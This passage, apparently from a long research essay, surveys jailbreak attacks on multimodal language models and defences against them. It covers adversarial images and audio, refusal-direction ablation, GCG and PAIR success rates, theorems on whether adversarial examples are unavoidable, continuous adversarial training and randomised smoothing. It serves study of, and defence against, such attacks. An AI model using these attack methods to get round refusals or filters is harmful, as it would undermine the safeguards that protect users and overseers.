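Audio tokens are also easy to disturb. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) altered speech to shift the features that several encoders extract from it, including the encoder of S3Tokenizer, a discrete speech tokenizer. The attack changed 99.88% of S3Tokenizer's tokens, while random noise with the same energy changed 56.12%. The study measured errors in transcription and understanding and did not attempt jailbreaks.

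Discrete tokens can make a model less reliable even without an attacker. In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025), a small language model received either discrete tokens or continuous features from the same encoder. The discrete version did consistently worse on recordings with varied accents and background noise, probably because a slight change near the boundary between two tokens produces a different token, while continuous features change only slightly. Extra training data narrowed the gap. In one test, it raised the discrete version's accuracy from 57% to 66% at recognising what speakers wanted.

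### Who would be protected

Many current models, including Gemma 4, keep continuous inputs anyway. According to Fang and colleagues, audio models such as Qwen3-Omni usually pass an encoder's features to the language model. Chen and colleagues found that continuous models were the most common type of speech model in 2025, partly because discrete tokens lose information. Discrete image tokenizers are becoming more common in systems that both read and generate images, because a model can generate image tokens the same way it generates words.

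Whether a model uses discrete tokens matters little to an attacker who runs it on their own computer and can alter it. Rando and colleagues found a direction in Chameleon's internal vectors that was responsible for refusals and subtracted it as the model ran. This attack succeeded on 81.3% of requests, a higher rate than any of their images achieved.

Discrete tokens could do more against an attacker who has a copy of the weights but must send the image to someone else's product. That product uses the real tokenizer. Among images that had worked with a stand-in for the tokenizer, the real one stopped all those made with the embedding stand-in and about a third of those made with the one-hot stand-in. Rando and colleagues report a 72.5% success rate for a universal image, but they made it with the embedding stand-in, and images made that way for single requests never worked without the stand-in.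 The remaining protection depends on attackers not using a better approximation of the tokenizer.

Discrete tokens show little sign of adding protection against an attacker without the weights. Adversarial images made on Chameleon didn't transfer to other models, but images made on continuous models rarely do either. Anyone who can type a request can also attack through text, and GCG, a text-only attack, succeeded on almost two thirds of requests to Chameleon.

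## Can a model with continuous inputs be made robust in principle?

Researchers who study image classifiers usually call a model robust if no small change to an ordinary picture alters its answer. Stopping every image jailbreak is harder, because the model would have to refuse a harmful request whatever picture came with it, even one that looks like coloured static. Most of the theory and nearly all of the guarantees concern small changes.

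### Mistakes close to almost every point

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a deliberately simple task. A small network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on, in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then used PGD to move points along the inner sphere, and found a mistake at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. This is much less than the distance of 1.25 between the nearest two of 10,000 random points.

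The explanation is geometric. The squares of a point's coordinates on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in $n$ dimensions a typical coordinate has a size of only $1/\sqrt{n}$. Whichever axis one picks, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. Suppose a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the sphere. The errors are farthest from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole, but in many dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. Whatever the model, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

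$$d \approx \frac{z(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z$ again converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For a sphere with as many dimensions as a small colour picture has values, and an error rate of 1%,

$$d \approx \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{2.33}{388} \approx 0.006$$

The distance from a typical point to the nearest point the model gets wrong is then at most about 0.006 times the radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each coordinate moves by about 0.6% of its typical size. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance, to about 0.012 times the radius.

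The bound no longer applies if the model makes no errors, which is possible on this task. A simpler network learned a perfect rule when it was trained on a continuous supply of new points. When the same network was trained on only a million points, well over half of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range. It still made no mistakes in 20 million tests, so ordinary testing could not distinguish it from the perfect network.

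### Why photographs may escape the theorem

Photographs do not lie evenly on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for pictures with colour values between 0 and 1. They considered any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible pictures. A random picture from that class is either misclassified already or within straight-line distance $r$ of a picture with a different label, with probability at least

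$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}$$

$U$ measures how concentrated the class is. It is the highest density of the class's pictures, relative to the density they would have if they were spread evenly over every possible combination of colours.

If two classes each filled half of that space evenly, $U$ would be 2, and with $r = 1$ the formula would give a probability above 99.9%. A distance of 1 spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each by about two-thirds of one colour level, which nobody would see.

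But suppose that every colour value in a class stays within half of its range. $U$ is then at least $2^{150{,}528}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $r$ reaches about 129. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical distance between two photographs in the standard ImageNet collection at about 130. The theorem would then guarantee only that an attacker can change the answer by changing a photograph about as much as swapping it for another would. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs also tend to have similar colours, which concentrates the classes further.

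The theorem gives a lower limit on vulnerability, and trained networks can be far more vulnerable than that, so this doesn't show that photographs are safe. Gilmer and colleagues found a gap between the two for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of about 6.6 from the rest. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows models that are much more robust at about the same accuracy.

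Shafahi and colleagues also examined whether the number of pixels itself affects vulnerability. They enlarged the digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before, once distances are rescaled to the larger picture. Ordinarily trained classifiers did become easier to fool as the pictures grew, much as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found, so part of the weakness comes from training.

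The variety of the pictures had a larger effect than the number of input values. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values and the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection have 3,072, but classifiers for the photographs were much easier to fool, even after training on attacked pictures. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data and on how one measures and limits the attacker's changes.

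Later proofs remove some assumptions but add others. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers a common type of image network at any width, but only with random weights, which training replaces.

### The size of a smooth model

Another pessimistic argument concerns the number of parameters. A function is smooth in the relevant sense if its output cannot change quickly as its input moves. The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the fastest rate of change anywhere, so a low value limits what a small perturbation can do. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions must have

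$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. Merely fitting the data takes about $n$ parameters. With that many, $L$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{d}$, or 388 for the small colour picture. Keeping $L$ near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, which is 150,528 times as many.

The proof is a counting argument. In many dimensions, a smooth function has almost the same value nearly everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match labels that vary at random. For one fixed function, the probability of fitting all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of models with $p$ parameters behaves like roughly $e^p$ different functions. There is a fair chance that at least one of them fits only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

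The law sets a minimum number of parameters for a robust model but does not rule one out. Bubeck and Sellke tried to estimate this minimum for real images, though they called the estimate highly speculative. For MNIST's 60,000 digits, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow. The resulting estimate is one to ten million parameters. This roughly matches the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million.

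For the 14 million photographs in ImageNet, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They also cite a study that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With that figure, $nd$, the number of images times the dimension, is 560 million, and networks of the necessary size already existed. The effective dimension is too uncertain for the estimate to settle whether models failed to be robust because they were too small.

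The law also assumes that the data are spread out roughly like a sphere or a mixture of spheres. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. The original law uses squared error, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to many of the classification losses that developers use.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about this issue. Yudkowsky expected trained networks to still have special inputs that break them, and doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would remove these inputs. Christiano guessed that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself, would succeed with a large enough model and enough data. The law is compatible with Christiano's guess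 but doesn't confirm it, because a large enough model may still learn a rough function.

### Behaviour that keeps some probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made an argument about text that doesn't depend on images or gradients. They treated a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

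$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt changes the balance in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If a sentence is more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, reading it shifts weight towards $P_-$. When an attacker writes sentences typical of $P_-$, each one multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how different the components are. After $k$ sentences, the odds of bad behaviour are roughly $\alpha e^{\beta k}$, which exceeds 1 once

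$$k > \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 in 66 million, so that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 18, and $\beta$ is 5, an attack prompt of four sentences is enough. Making the bad component a million times rarer adds only about three more. The full theorem includes a small safety margin. Similar results cover protective instructions that a developer puts at the start of the prompt, and systems that pick the best of several replies. Both defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't make the attack impossible.

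Wolf and colleagues tested this on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. They could not extract the bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used that copy to write the prompts. The original model began to behave the same way after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula predicted. However, disagreeable statements are far milder than the content that jailbreaks are meant to produce, and the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for the component in the theorem.

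The theorem's proof also requires the model to have a component that stays bad whatever the prompt contains and remains distinguishable from the good one as the prompt gets longer. A model that might produce a harmful sentence only through a rare accident of sampling need not have such a component. The usual summary, that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be prompted, is therefore too broad, since language models give every sequence of tokens some probability. The theorem would also not apply if training removed the component completely or if a separate filter read the reply.

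If the conditions hold, a text-only model is already breakable in principle, and an image could make it easier for an attacker to reach the same component.

### Filters that clean the input

Developers could also leave the model unchanged and use a filter that rewrites each input before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter cannot be continuous, leave every safe input unchanged and make every unsafe input safe, if one can move gradually between any two inputs. Images nearly meet this condition, but the main form of the theorem doesn't apply directly to text.

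A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1 and only those below 0.5 are safe. The filter must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is unsafe.

The example also shows how little the basic theorem guarantees. A filter that maps every $x$ above 0.5 to $1 - x$ is continuous and makes all those inputs safe, leaving a single borderline failure. Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition to prove that a whole region stays unsafe. Roughly, danger must rise faster near the boundary than the filter can reduce it. The theorem doesn't cover safety training, checks on the reply or filters that reject some inputs. Rejection is discontinuous, and many products already use it.

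### What human vision suggests

People recognise objects in complex photographs and don't seem to be fooled by changes of one or two colour levels. This is some evidence against the idea that high-dimensional images make vulnerability to tiny adversarial changes unavoidable. The evidence is incomplete because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system to search for the picture most likely to fool them.

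*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo approximated that search. They trained image classifiers on attacked pictures until the classifiers resisted small perturbations, then searched for larger perturbations that still changed the classifiers' answers. People who saw the resulting pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, but random noise of the same size had no effect on them. The perturbations had a total size of up to 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of size 30 changes each colour value by about 20 levels.

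The essay interprets this as a sign that adversarial training can bring a model's perception closer to a person's. The result also means that a fairly small change to an ordinary photograph can change human judgments. A model that copied human vision perfectly would still be robust only up to a limit, and people could see a perturbation of that size.

### Cheap attacks in training

Continuity also helps defenders. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the worst input it can find for the current model, then adjusts the weights to handle it. This search is slow with text. R2D2, an earlier method, used GCG, which took 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes to make one adversarial example.

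*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) searched the space of embeddings instead of tokens and needed ten forward and ten backward passes. Each weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2, and the whole training run took at least 299 times less computation.

Their method, called CAT, adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. It first looks for the vectors that make a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ most likely:

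$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon} \log p(\hat{y} \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

It then changes the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely when those vectors are present. Ordinary conversations in the training data help keep the model useful. A variant called CAPO replaces these conversations with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

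Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models against text attacks on 40 harmful requests. In one attack, PAIR, another language model keeps rewording a request until it works. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to a model trained with R2D2 and on 10% of requests to a model from the same family trained with CAT. After CAPO training, Phi-3-Mini, a small model, resisted all of the attacks in the main evaluation. The same training without the perturbations did not make the model more robust, so the perturbations were essential.

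A model's loss under continuous attack also had a correlation of 0.99 with its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, which is too few to establish a general rule.

Some of the trained models had learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a request for bomb-making instructions that began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same dependence on phrasing in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless commands.

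Xhonneux and colleagues describe latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues developed at about the same time. This method perturbs the vectors in the hidden layers without targeting any particular harmful reply. In some cases it made a model more likely to stop responding to hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in its training data.

### From embeddings to words

It isn't obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should help against text attacks. The perturbation radius ε was between 0.05 and 0.1 of the average length of an embedding. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length would be about 1.4 lengths apart, or 14 to 28 times the radius, so the perturbed vectors probably never came close to the embedding of another real token.

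Fu and Wang (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They analysed a much simplified transformer that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. For this model, they proved an upper bound on the error that an attacker can cause by altering the examples themselves, and the bound falls as the radius used in training grows. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls, and a regression problem has no equivalent of a refusal.

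They also trained six chat models with CAT and tested each with six text attacks on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the success rates of two of these attacks, averaged over five attempts per request. The last two columns give the percentage of ordinary instructions for which a judge model preferred the chat model's answer to an older OpenAI model's answer.

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | Answer quality, before | Answer quality, after |
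|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 64.4 | 7.8 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 41.8 | 5.0 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 46.2 | 15.2 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

Training took about 15 minutes for most of the models and made both attacks much less effective. It also lowered the quality of the answers, most severely on Mistral. An attacker who can try several times would succeed more often than these averages.

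Fu and Wang proposed adding a term to the training objective that makes the embedding matrix stretch different directions more evenly. With this term, Vicuna's answer quality rose from 37% to 65%, while GCG's success rate rose slightly, to 16%. The theory may explain little of the gain, because the new version also gave the safety part of the objective a fifth of its former weight, and strengthening the new term fivefold had no consistent effect.

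Researchers have since trained models on a mix of continuous and discrete attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the training with little extra computation. The paper also reports that training against adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows as the square of the training length.

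A defense against one kind of attack often doesn't work against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found this for models that rank or grade text in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Training on perturbed embeddings did little against an attacker who inserts whole sentences, and combining training methods worked better than using any one alone. These models don't write replies, so the finding applies to chatbots only by analogy.

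None of Fu and Wang's six attacks used images or embeddings. CAT trains a model to resist small changes to the embeddings of a written request. Schwinn and colleagues added extra vectors after the request and let them change without limit. An image also adds soft tokens. Good results against GCG are therefore weak evidence of robustness to either embedding attacks like theirs or image attacks.

### Guarantees from added noise

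Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Randomised smoothing can, for a limited set of changes. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gives the winning answer to a yes-or-no question, the vote cannot change for any perturbation with a total size below

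$$R = \sigma\, z(p)$$

The proof uses the same kind of geometry as the pessimistic theorems. Among all models that answer "yes" on 99% of noisy copies, the most fragile has a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away from the original picture. If the picture moves less than that distance, the model still answers "yes" on most noisy copies.

With colour values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16. A change of this size, spread evenly over 150,528 values, alters each by about three-quarters of a colour level. An attacker who concentrated the change could move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, but not two. This guarantee requires severe noise, with a standard deviation of half the colour range. The defender also has to estimate $p$, and showing with 95% confidence that it is at least 0.99 requires about 300 noisy copies, all of which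 must agree.

One could use the method to decide whether a chatbot should answer a request that includes a picture. This would require hundreds of runs for each picture, and the guarantee would cover only pictures close to that one.

### Small changes and arbitrary pictures

A guarantee of this kind is useful only if the model already handles the starting image correctly, but a malicious user can start from any image. If an image of static already jailbreaks the model, a certificate for it would prove only that nearby images do too.

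Covering every picture with small neighbourhoods is hopeless. With ε = 16/255, each colour value can take at most 33 of its 256 levels, so the number of neighbourhoods would have to be at least

$$\left(\frac{256}{33}\right)^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{133{,}900}$$

A robust model must learn a rule that also holds far from its training pictures. The distance theorems matter less here, because an attacker who can submit any input needs only one error, however far it is from an ordinary photograph. The spheres experiment suggests that a model can contain such errors even when millions of random tests find none. The model's defence then depends on attackers not finding the errors, and gradients make them easier to find.

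Jailbreaks are simpler than misclassification in one respect. If an attacker changes a photograph of a dog enough, it stops being a photograph of a dog, so a classifier can't be expected to give the same answer for every perturbation. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that adversarial training requires developers to know which changes to allow and the correct answer after each one. When the harm is in the written request, the correct answer is almost always a refusal, whatever the picture. Developers could therefore train on unrestricted pictures and still know what the model should do.

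A system could go further and let a separate model decide whether to refuse based on the written request alone. No picture could influence that decision, so for these requests the system would be exactly as robust as its text check. Robustness to arbitrary pictures is therefore possible in principle for part of the problem. This doesn't help when the text is harmless and the harmful content is in the picture, as in the attacks of Shayegani and colleagues or the visual ciphers of Azulay and colleagues. Some component then has to interpret the picture, and an attacker can try to mislead that component.

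Guarantees for small changes are more useful when the attacker is a third party, because the picture may have to look normal and the victim's request is innocent. Robust encoders, such as the fine-tuned tokenizers of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, can help here, but they would still pass on the content of a picture that an attacker designed from scratch.

### Whether a new input weakens the whole system

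An attacker who can use several inputs needs only the cheapest attack that works. If $C$ stands for the cost of breaking a model by each route, the cost that matters is

$$\min(C_{\text{text}},\ C_{\text{image}},\ C_{\text{both}})$$

For a model with fixed weights, accepting images can lower this minimum, either through images alone or through attacks that split a request between inputs. It cannot raise the minimum, because the attacker can always leave the image out.

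However, developers rarely keep the weights fixed when they add vision. The further training can weaken a model's refusals, but it can also strengthen them if it includes new safety data. A product that accepts images can therefore be safer overall than its text-only predecessor. The argument shows only that the same product would be at least as safe with its image input switched off.

How much the minimum falls depends on the attacker. Bailey and colleagues' text attack on LLaVA produced nearly as many jailbreaks as their best images, so for an attacker who has access to gradients, images mainly save computation. Even that saving may matter little, because an attacker who has the weights doesn't need images.

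Images optimised on other models rarely work on a commercial model, and an outsider's easiest attack is often to reword the request. Images made without gradients can still help. Azulay and colleagues' visual cipher and text riddle did about equally well on Claude Haiku 4.5. If the two methods worked on different requests, an attacker who tried both would do better than one who used only text.

Audio input can expose a model to attackers who have no access to its text input. A bystander cannot type into another person's voice assistant but can play a sound near its microphone. Chen and colleagues' third-party attack depended on the microphone and would have been impossible against a text-only assistant. On a web page, by contrast, a third party can plant text as well as images, though images gave finer control over the output in Bailey and colleagues' tests.

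Other inputs matter more as text defences improve, because an attacker can choose the easiest input. Suppose that breaking a model takes 100 units of effort through text and 10 through an image. If text attacks come to require a hundred times more effort, the attacker can still use an image for 10 units. If only image attacks become that much harder, the attacker can switch to text for 100. A defence that acts on internal vectors shared by all inputs could make both kinds of attack harder at once, as Circuit Breakers appeared to do on Chameleon against attacks that were not designed to get around it.
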